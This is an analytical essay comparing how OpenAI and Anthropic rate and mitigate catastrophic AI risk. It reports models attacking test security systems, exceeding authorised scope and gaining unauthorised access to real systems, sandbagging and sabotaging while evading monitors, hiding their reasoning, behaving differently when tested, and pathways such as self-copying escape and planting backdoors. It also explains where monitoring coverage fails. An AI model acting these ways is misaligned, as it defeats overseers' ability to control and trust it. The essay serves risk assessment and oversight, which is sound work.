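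*Path to Astra* links to OpenAI's April 2025 announcement when it refers to the framework. That version has no Critical standard to compare these requirements with, though OpenAI could argue that they were the missing standard. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same words it uses for High.

### How good the evidence for Astra's safeguards is

In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but it would not be enough on its own against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including classifiers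 that block harmful exchanges and staff who look for abuse afterwards.

The comparison with Sol may also overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company wrote one fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so those models do worse on it. If the 59% came from a similar set, it understates how well Sol would do against new attacks. For the system card's tests, OpenAI sensibly got half of the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used to train Astra.

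OpenAI also tested whether Astra would stay within its task. It gave the models the hardest problems from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests. With 100 tests, for example, its true rate could still be about 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

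Monitoring is the second layer of protection, for when the model does misbehave. Automated monitors check its actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and can stop a task. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes managed to carry out sabotage, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing.

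This makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80. Forty flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitors still caught 80%, or that it misbehaved 80 times and they caught half. If the flags depended on reading the chain of thought, the count alone can't distinguish these cases. OpenAI's tests without monitors, such as the one based on the break-in, make it more likely that Astra misbehaved less, but they don't show how much of the drop in flags this explains.

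### Which input changed

OpenAI responded to Astra's increased capability by strengthening the safeguards and limiting exposure, meaning who can use the dangerous capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the safeguards as aimed at both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. At first OpenAI gave access for advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers, and it planned an access programme for defenders later.

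The limit on exposure is weaker than it sounds because it depends mostly on the safeguards. OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed, and ordinary customers use it too. The main barrier between those customers and its advanced cyber abilities is a set of refusals and classifiers, so anyone who gets past these safeguards has in effect got past the access limit as well. A team that counted limited exposure and safeguards as independent protections would therefore overstate how safe the deployment was.

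OpenAI made a cleaner change to exposure in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released a model built for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. Other people couldn't trick GPT-6 Cyber into helping them because they couldn't reach it. The main remaining dangers were a malicious customer, a stolen account and the model's own behaviour, but defenders got a lot of use out of the model. OpenAI says its researchers found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity.

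The Critical rating describes the model, so it doesn't change with exposure. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to every approved customer in the same access tier within weeks. If that increased the number of users tenfold, the rating would still be Critical, though the chance of a stolen account would probably rise a lot. To address this, the framework requires new reports if a significant change in deployment makes the old ones no longer reasonably applicable, and OpenAI decides whether a change meets that condition.

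### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report identifies the kind of failure, but not the individual tests or a passing score.

Restricting access would have helped less with this problem. Vetting customers keeps out people who want to cause harm, but a model can exceed its instructions even when an honest customer is using it. OpenAI had to either change the model's behaviour or use controls strong enough to contain it.

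OpenAI probably made the decision by judgement rather than by applying a published threshold. High and Critical are levels of capability, and the framework has no equivalent levels for alignment. Its nearest equivalent is a suggestion that large-scale testing should show the model "consistently" acting in line with its user's instructions or goals, but it gives no figure. OpenAI may well have had an internal pass mark, since it says it strengthened its alignment "thresholds" and it introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI's own teams can use an unpublished pass mark as a target, but outsiders can't tell whether the company applied it or made an exception.

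The case also shows that some safeguards carry over between models better than others. Under the framework, OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, and it can apply the same identity checks to each new model. It can't assume that alignment will carry over too. OpenAI reported staying within scope as one of Astra's main improvements, but the next version apparently failed at it.

### Whether OpenAI has rewritten the rules

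In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, after the break-in and the first warning about Astra, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework, and that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite already under way.

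By mid-November OpenAI had changed its practices, but it does not seem to have published a new version of its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. The 2025 version of the framework lacked these controls or only sketched them. Until OpenAI adds them to the framework, it can change them without revising its central commitment. California would presumably also find it harder to fine the company under SB-53 for abandoning them.

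### Robinson's criticism

David Robinson led the drafting of the 2025 framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing a company that "has thrived by trial and error".

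In the extracts that thezvi reproduces, Robinson argues that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws to the culture of the companies. He wants them to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one human error can't cause a disaster. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he thinks that releasing models and then fixing the problems that appear "guarantees periodic failures".

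Some people who know the company agreed with at least part of this. Joshua Achiam, who had overlapped with him there, called the point about safety engineering "substantial and correct". Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, said he regretted helping to popularise "iterative deployment", the idea that companies should learn by releasing models gradually. He objected to releasing models with flaws the company already knows about, since that speeds up the release without teaching anyone much. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a great success, and that it was how people would have learned if models had become too dangerous to scale much further. Brundage answered that people mean very different things by the term, and that he regretted the licence it gave to sloppiness.

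Robinson's other criticism affects the inputs. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his concern that a model may recognise an alignment test, behave well to get a good result, and then act differently in use. The Astra system card also lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limit of its alignment results. Adding layers of safeguards doesn't necessarily solve this. Two pumps protect a nuclear plant only if the same fault can't disable both. Similarly, a model that could recognise tests might also be able to hide its reasoning from monitors. The alignment results and the monitoring would then fail together, although a Safeguards Report might present them as separate reasons for confidence.

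The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* quotes OpenAI's brief reply only as saying that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* has a longer version, in which OpenAI also says that it makes sure models don't develop beyond its ability to manage them, and that it will pause training or delay launches when necessary. OpenAI's record partly supports this. The summer's pause came after agents had already broken into another company, which is the pattern Robinson objects to, but OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it.

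## How Anthropic builds its misalignment risk rating

OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are and then judges whether its safeguards are good enough, whereas Anthropic rates the risk that remains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic breaks the rating into a sum of products and supports it with eight numbered claims, so outsiders can see which claims matter most to the rating.

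The rating covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. The worry is that a model working inside an organisation could misuse its access to code, data or decisions in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research. Such harm might take years to appear, so nobody can check the rating by counting catastrophes the way IIHS can count road deaths. Anthropic has to estimate the inputs from how its models behave and how well its staff can watch them.

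### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general (*diffuse sandbagging*) or undermine particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by leaving backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could escape control by copying itself to outside computers or by running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

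The total expected harm has three parts:

total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or another AI model plants on purpose. The other two parts cover misalignment that nobody intended.

Anthropic then divides the harm through the eight pathways by the kind of misalignment that causes it. Known misalignment is what people have already observed in the models. Unknown misalignment can be *pervasive*, which means that it affects behaviour across a wide range of situations, or *context-dependent*, which means that it appears only in particular ones. (Unknown misalignment counts only if it is severe, presumably because a mild form couldn't cause a catastrophe.) For each kind, the expected harm is a product:

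harm = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it exists and nobody intervenes × chance that safeguards fail to prevent the harm

Anthropic gives most of these quantities a level in words:

| Part of the total | Quantity | Level | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Chance that it exists | High | People have observed it |
| Known | Expected harm if it exists | Low | Claim 2 |
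| Known | Chance that safeguards fail | Low | Claim 5 |
| Unknown pervasive | Chance that it exists | Very low | Claim 3 |
| Unknown pervasive | Expected harm if it exists | None given | – |
| Unknown pervasive | Chance that safeguards fail | Somewhat low | Claim 6 |
| Unknown context-dependent | Chance that it exists and expected harm, combined | Low | Claim 4 |
| Unknown context-dependent | Chance that safeguards fail | Low | Claim 5 |
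| Other pathways | Whole term | Low | Claim 7 |
| Engineered misalignment | Whole term | Low | Claim 8 |

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the other claims depend on it, but it has no row because it isn't an estimate of any one quantity.

The formula multiplies ratings given in words, so its result is imprecise. If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, the known term could be anywhere from 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a hundredfold range. A team could also make its safeguards several times better without changing any of the ratings. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the argument fits together than for calculating a result.

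Anthropic's earlier reports divided the evidence differently. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". It relied mainly on two general points, that the models probably had no consistent dangerous goals and that they probably couldn't carry out complex sabotage without someone noticing, before looking at individual pathways. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed the same eight pathways one by one, with a further entry for any others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, divides the evidence in its first Frontier Risk Report into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether their circumstances would let them).

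A list of pathways makes it easier for a team to see what to fix than the August formula does. If the worst pathway is backdoors in code, the team knows to improve code review, whereas "unknown context-dependent misalignment" doesn't point to any particular system. The August formula makes it easier to see when several pathways look safe for the same reason. Anthropic kept some of the list's benefit by also including pathway-specific assessments in the August report.

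### An example with invented numbers

None of the following numbers come from Anthropic. Let 1 stand for a full catastrophe, and leave out other pathways and engineered misalignment. Suppose known misalignment certainly exists, would cause expected harm of 0.01 if nobody intervened, and gets past safeguards 10% of the time. Unknown pervasive misalignment has a 0.1% chance of existing, would be a full catastrophe, and gets past safeguards half the time. For unknown context-dependent misalignment, the chance and the harm together come to 0.01, and safeguards fail 10% of the time:

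1 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0025

Claim 5 supports the 10% failure rate in two of these terms, so one improvement to the safeguards could reduce both:

| Change | Known | Unknown pervasive | Unknown context-dependent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| Halve the failure rate in Claim 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Halve the failure rate in Claim 6 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 0.00225 |
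| Claim 1 is false, and pervasive misalignment is ten times as likely | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The same, and safeguards fail half the time in every term | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

If Claim 1 is true, the team should clearly work on the safeguards in Claim 5. If it is false, the total is at least 0.007, nearly three times the original. Most of that comes from pervasive misalignment, so halving the failure rate in Claim 6 would remove 0.0025 while halving the one in Claim 5 would remove only 0.001. (The total would probably be higher than 0.007, because a model with strong covert capabilities would also get past safeguards more often.)

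The team doesn't know whether Claim 1 is true, but it can work out how much doubt would change its choice. With these numbers, it should choose the Claim 5 improvement unless it thinks Claim 1 has more than a one in three chance of being false. The cutoff falls to 23% if the Claim 5 improvement is monitoring that wouldn't work at all against a covert model, while the Claim 6 measure still would. A measure that limits what the model can reach may therefore be a better choice than the formula implies, because it can work even when nobody detects that the model is misaligned.

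### Claim 1, which most of the others depend on

"Covert capabilities" is Anthropic's term for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight people use to evaluate and control it. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving evidence that Anthropic's staff or monitors would notice.

Claim 1 matters because much of the rest of the argument relies on having looked for misalignment and not found it. That is good evidence that misalignment is absent only if a misaligned model would probably have been detected. If Claim 1 is false, much of the evidence weakens at once, much as a common-cause failure in a nuclear plant disables several safety systems together.

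Claim 3 shows the problem best. Anthropic uses four lines of evidence to argue that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", though it describes the support from each one more cautiously:

| Evidence | What it suggests about unknown pervasive misalignment |
| --- | --- |
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments that deliberately trained models to be misaligned | Somewhat unlikely |
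| The particular training that produced the current models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The assessment of the current models' alignment | Unlikely |

Earlier models had similar training, and Anthropic hadn't found this kind of misalignment in them. In the experiments with deliberately misaligned models, the bad behaviour was not subtle, so Anthropic expects it would notice something similar in a real model. It also thinks a model is unlikely to behave badly in use if its training showed no sign of this. The models had many chances to reveal a problem during the alignment assessment, and Anthropic tested whether the results would still hold if a model knew it was being tested.

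The deliberate experiments are probably the weakest of these. Training a model to misbehave shows how models with that training act, but a model that became misaligned by accident might misbehave more subtly. Anthropic became less confident in this evidence after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

Four moderately good reasons to think a model isn't misaligned can add up to a strong one if they are independent. In another invented example, 10% of models with this kind of training are pervasively misaligned, and each line of evidence misses a misaligned model half the time but never raises a false alarm. If the four are independent, a misaligned model has a one in sixteen chance of getting past all of them, and a model that gets past all four has a 0.7% chance of being misaligned. But if one misaligned model in ten is good enough at hiding to get past everything, that chance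 rises to 1.7%, and adding more tests of the same kind could never bring it below 1.1%.

A team in that position would do better to work on Claim 1. If the share of misaligned models that can hide from everything fell from one in ten to one in a hundred, the original four lines of evidence would lower the chance of misalignment to 0.8%.

Covert capability is defined relative to the oversight in place, so a team can reduce this input by improving the oversight, without changing the model. A model that can deceive today's monitors may not be able to deceive better ones. It's less obvious how to reduce covert capability by changing the model, since the skills a model needs to hide its plans overlap with those that make it useful.

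Measuring covert capability is harder. Testers can tell a model to carry out a forbidden side task and see whether the monitors notice. A high success rate is clear evidence of a problem, but a low one could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it chose not to show it. The limitations Anthropic lists for its assessment include the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, and notice tests more often, than it believes.

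Training can also make the measurement worse. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, goes through topics in the August report, including the exposure of the models' chain of thought to grading pressure. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reassuring reasoning regardless of what it is going to do. Fewer alarms from the monitors would then be as hard to interpret as the drop in flags for Astra.

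The August report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A model might well find a gap in the argument that people missed, but its approval is poor evidence for Claim 1 because a model with strong covert capabilities could also approve the report.

### Known misalignment

Claim 2 is that the misalignment seen so far has low expected harm. Anthropic finds some of the examples concerning but not catastrophic. It thinks the models were trying to do their assigned tasks well, and it found no evidence of hidden aims. This evidence had two gaps. Sandbagging is hard to detect, because a model that holds back looks much like one that can't do better. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

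A team can change this input more directly than most of the others. Once people know about a bad behaviour, they can train against it or remove the tool that makes it dangerous, then check new transcripts for it. Training works only if it removes the behaviour rather than teaching the model to hide it. If the model learns to hide it, known misalignment becomes unknown misalignment, and the known term falls while the risk stays the same or grows.

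The measurement also depends on which transcripts people search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The search missed some transcripts that it should have covered, including one that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

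Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that similar break-ins were rare in the transcripts Anthropic searched, but it isn't evidence about sandbagging, which doesn't require internet access. The second stage relied on Claude to report other Claude models' behaviour honestly, so it too depends partly on Claim 1. When Anthropic published these results on 9 September, it still hadn't assessed the transcripts from the UK institute.

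The first search could easily have been recorded as complete. A team that wanted a low figure for known misalignment would have had little reason to check for missing transcripts. Preparing the material for an outside reviewer exposed the gap before the reviewer had read any of it.

### Misalignment that appears only in some situations

The evidence for Claim 4 is similar to the evidence for Claim 3 but weaker, because context-dependent misalignment appears less often. If a model misbehaves in one situation in 10,000, then 1,000 tests on randomly chosen situations have about a 90% chance of missing it. Testers can improve their odds by focusing on situations where misbehaviour seems most likely, though they might guess wrong.

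Anthropic therefore also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and it thinks current models aren't capable enough. This argument is sensible for now, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A team can still make a catastrophe harder to cause by giving the model fewer permissions, which would also lower the expected harm from known misalignment.

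The formula may count Anthropic's monitoring twice. If avoiding detection is one of the things a model has to get right, monitoring already helps lower Claim 4's estimate. The formula then multiplies that estimate by Claim 5's chance that safeguards fail, which is low partly because of the same monitoring. For instance, suppose nine out of ten attempts would fail only because monitors catch them. The team can account for this by reducing the expected harm to a tenth or by setting the safeguard failure rate at 10%. If it does both, it reports a hundredth of the harm expected without monitoring, when the true figure is a tenth.

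### Whether safeguards would prevent the harm

Anthropic has more control over its safeguards than over a model's goals. It describes two broad types of safeguard for its internal use of models. Some check what models have already done, and others prevent an action or limit its effects. The second type includes isolated computing environments, human review of code changes and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone copying it would need).

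For most reversible threats inside Anthropic, Claim 5 depends on a chain of four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would be covered by monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would act in time to prevent the harm. A team can work on each step separately.

In a hypothetical case, a model makes five harmful attempts, monitoring covers 80% of the places where it works, and the monitors catch half of the attempts they cover. After a detection, staff prevent the harm 90% of the time. If each attempt is equally likely to happen in any of those places, the monitors have a 92% chance of catching at least one, and the safeguards fail about 17% of the time.

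But a model that does one kind of job may make all its attempts in the same place. If that place is in the uncovered 20%, nobody will notice however many attempts it makes. This changes how often the safeguards fail, and which improvement is better:

| Safeguards, if all five attempts fall in one place | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| As described | 30% |
| Monitors catch 90% of the attempts they cover, up from 50% | 28% |
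| Monitoring covers everywhere | 13% |

The catch rate is easier to measure than coverage, because testers can plant attempts where the monitors are running and count how many the monitors catch. Measuring coverage requires a complete list of where models are running. If coverage is low, a team could raise the catch rate from 50% to 90% and barely reduce the risk. OpenAI had monitors but didn't apply them to every run, and one of the cases thezvi picks out from Anthropic's report involved unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

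Monitoring after the event also helps less when a single success can't be undone. Anthropic treats these irreversible threats separately, and thinks the most likely are a model copying itself to outside computers or secretly continuing to run on Anthropic's own. In the invented case, the safeguards have a 64% chance of failing against a single attempt. Preventive measures matter more here, and people can test some of them without knowing the model's intentions, for example by checking whether an isolated system can reach the outside world.

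Anthropic argues separately that diffuse sandbagging, where a model holds back effort, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that people might catch it. The argument relies mainly on the first point, because sandbagging is difficult to catch. Anthropic expects customers' use of the models to be less likely to cause catastrophic harm than internal use, partly because it thinks outside organisations use models more conservatively. It says only that such harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A team at Anthropic can do less about this input, since the customer decides what the model can access.

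Claim 6, about pervasive misalignment, is also only "somewhat likely". A model that was misaligned across most of its work could cause trouble in many places at once, and it might be doing some of the monitoring or writing the monitoring code. Anthropic relies more on the argument that this kind of misalignment is very unlikely than on being able to contain it. Containment could be improved, but a team whose rating already gives pervasive misalignment a very small weight could lower that rating only slightly by working on it.

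### Risks outside the list

Claims 7 and 8 cover the rest of the total in much less detail. For Claim 7, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and that the eight pathways are the most important ones it found. It may be right, but the list has the same completeness uncertainty as a nuclear risk model.

More work on the list of pathways can reduce harm if it leads to a new safeguard, but adding a ninth pathway doesn't reduce harm by itself. It moves some harm from one part of the formula to another, and the total may seem to rise because the new pathway now has an explicit estimate. A team that wanted a low rating would have a reason to leave the list as it was.

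Claim 8 is about someone deliberately planting misalignment. Anthropic argues that this would be hard to do without being caught, and that few people would want to, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. The point about motive seems weaker, because someone might want a model that secretly serves their own interests and accept or underestimate the risk of catastrophe. A team can't do much about motives, but it can limit who can change the training data and require a second person to approve each change. An outside auditor could check both controls.

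### METR's review

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

Those two positions are compatible because the formula is only one way to reach the rating. A reviewer could think that the formula counts the same evidence twice, or that its verbal levels are too vague to multiply, and still believe that today's models would struggle to cause a catastrophe. In that case, the reviewer's agreement supports the overall rating more than it supports the inputs. A team can't assume that the factor with the highest level is the best one to work on just because an outside group agreed with the overall rating.

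Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Reviewers in that position can look for missing pathways and check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but they can't verify that monitoring covers as much as Anthropic says or that Anthropic's staff missed nothing in the transcripts. Claim 1 is especially hard for them to judge because it concerns how much the report's own writers might have overlooked.

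Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing, and that they made minor changes in response to its comments before publication but didn't change any conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the incentive problem remains, since reviewers who know that a company can block publication may soften their criticism from the start.

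METR had already reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it saw drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic also asked METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team whether the redactions were appropriate. This access let METR judge what information was withheld from the public, but would not necessarily reveal gaps in Anthropic's own information.

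Five days before METR published the October 2026 review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their work under the older terms and didn't have this access. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. Under the new arrangement, METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

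This kind of access could make several inputs better targets. If it extends to the monitoring systems, METR could choose its own sample of model activity, look for gaps in monitoring, and plant test attempts that Anthropic's teams hadn't seen. That would make it harder for a team to improve its catch rate by preparing for familiar tests. Claim 1 would remain the hardest to check, because an evaluator who sees everything Anthropic's staff see can still miss what a model has hidden from all of them.

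## What has changed Anthropic's risk ratings, and what the ratings decide

Anthropic has rated its misalignment risk at least four times since October 2025. The wording changed each time, but the level changed only once:

| Date | Models | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Models in use by summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
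| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |

Bowman and colleagues wrote the first of these. Anthropic's first full Risk Report, also from February 2026, kept the "very low" rating. The August rating was apparently still the latest in early December. Anthropic's policy calls for a new Risk Report every three to six months, so the next one should appear by mid-February 2027.

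### A rise within one band

By April, Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to get through difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions of the model had actively hidden what they were doing. Anthropic didn't think this meant a significantly higher risk of seriously harmful actions, but it wrote that the risk was higher than before.

If "very low" means any chance of catastrophe below 0.2% (an invented figure), the chance could rise ninefold, from 0.02% to 0.18%, without changing the rating, while a further rise to 0.21% would change it. Readers could tell from the phrase "but higher" that the risk had increased, but a team couldn't tell from it how much better its monitoring would have to be to undo the increase.

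The August change did cross into the next band. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. But it attributed the higher rating to increased overall uncertainty, and thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Those two positions can be consistent if the rating is an average of the possible risk levels, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose Anthropic was 90% sure that the chance of catastrophe was 0.05%, and thought it would otherwise be 1%. The average is 0.145%, which is "very low" on the invented scale. If the incidents cut its confidence to 80%, the average rises to 0.24%, which is "low", even though 0.05% is still the most likely figure.

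A rating that rises for this reason doesn't identify any one input as the cause. A team could fix the misconfiguration behind the incidents, but that wouldn't show whether Anthropic had misjudged its models in other ways. Better evidence about covert capabilities might show this, but the average would also fall if Anthropic just felt more confident after a few months without incidents.

### Eleven months without classifiers

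The August report also revised the rating for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning known kinds that people with basic scientific training might build with a model's help. Anthropic uses classifiers to block such help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on conversations with the contractors who supply human feedback for training.

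iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) explains how this happened. About 50,000 vetted contractors used the feedback platforms, and their traffic carried a flag that Anthropic had intended only for its own staff. The flag switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached any monitoring system. Anthropic could find them only by going back to the raw transcripts. The February Risk Report, which came out while the gap was still open, hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

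rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts this as one of two threat models that moved up in severity, neither of them beyond "low", and describes the change as retroactive. Unlike the misalignment revision, it told a team what to fix. Anthropic had to run the classifiers on contractor traffic and stop one flag from disabling two safeguards at once. It could then check the repair by sending a test request through every route into the models.

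The gap would have been hard to see in an average. Suppose the classifiers stop 95% of dangerous requests wherever they run, and contractors make 1% of all requests. Not running the classifiers on contractors' requests raises the share of dangerous requests that get through from 5% to only about 6%. But the classifiers would not have checked any requests from someone who became a contractor in order to misuse the models.

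After finding the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations from the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. This is fairly reassuring about the past if Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts. iXBT also reports a second lapse, in which several contractors obtained a key to models including Mythos Preview. That model ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic said that discovering the gap made other, unknown problems more likely.

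The rating therefore got worse about four months after the gap had ended, because Anthropic had learned how bad its earlier protection was.

Anthropic also changed the threshold for *novel* weapons, and iXBT describes the change as a softening. The old wording covered models that significantly help dangerous groups. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the threshold only if it can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team wouldn't need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a model that crossed the old threshold could fall short of the new one without being any safer.

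### METR's earlier reviews

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low", though it found some of the supporting subclaims weak. Jurkovic and colleagues reached a similar position on the August report.

METR was more critical of the February section on automated research, which covers AI systems speeding up AI development. METR (2026) found in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

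Sample size alone can matter a lot. If 15 researchers all say that a model couldn't replace a colleague, up to 18% of all researchers could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises no problem with the presentation, presumably because Anthropic had corrected it, but METR still found the conclusion unsupported.

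METR's larger objection was that the argument focused on full automation. AI could speed up research substantially well before it replaced researchers, and this could also be dangerous. METR recommended a larger survey with finer-grained answers, along with other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. Better measurement wouldn't itself make any model safer, but a team needs to know how fast models are improving to tell whether its safeguards are keeping pace.

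### What a rating decides

Before February 2026, Anthropic used capability levels to decide whether it could develop and deploy a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original Responsible Scaling Policy defined these levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

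Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred responding flexibly rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

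Anthropic must still publish Risk Reports and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. It must keep its existing protections against non-novel weapons at least as strong as they are now. It must also keep its practices in line with what its Risk Reports describe, or track and report the differences. The classifier gap shows why this last promise needs checking, since Anthropic didn't know its practice differed.

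The policy attaches these consequences to particular findings:

| Finding | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| Misalignment risk moves from "very low" to "low" | None specified |
| An internal model poses significantly more risk than any model already analysed in public | Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days |
| A model crosses the research threshold, and the Risk Report has significant redactions | At least one outside reviewer sees a fuller version and publishes comments |
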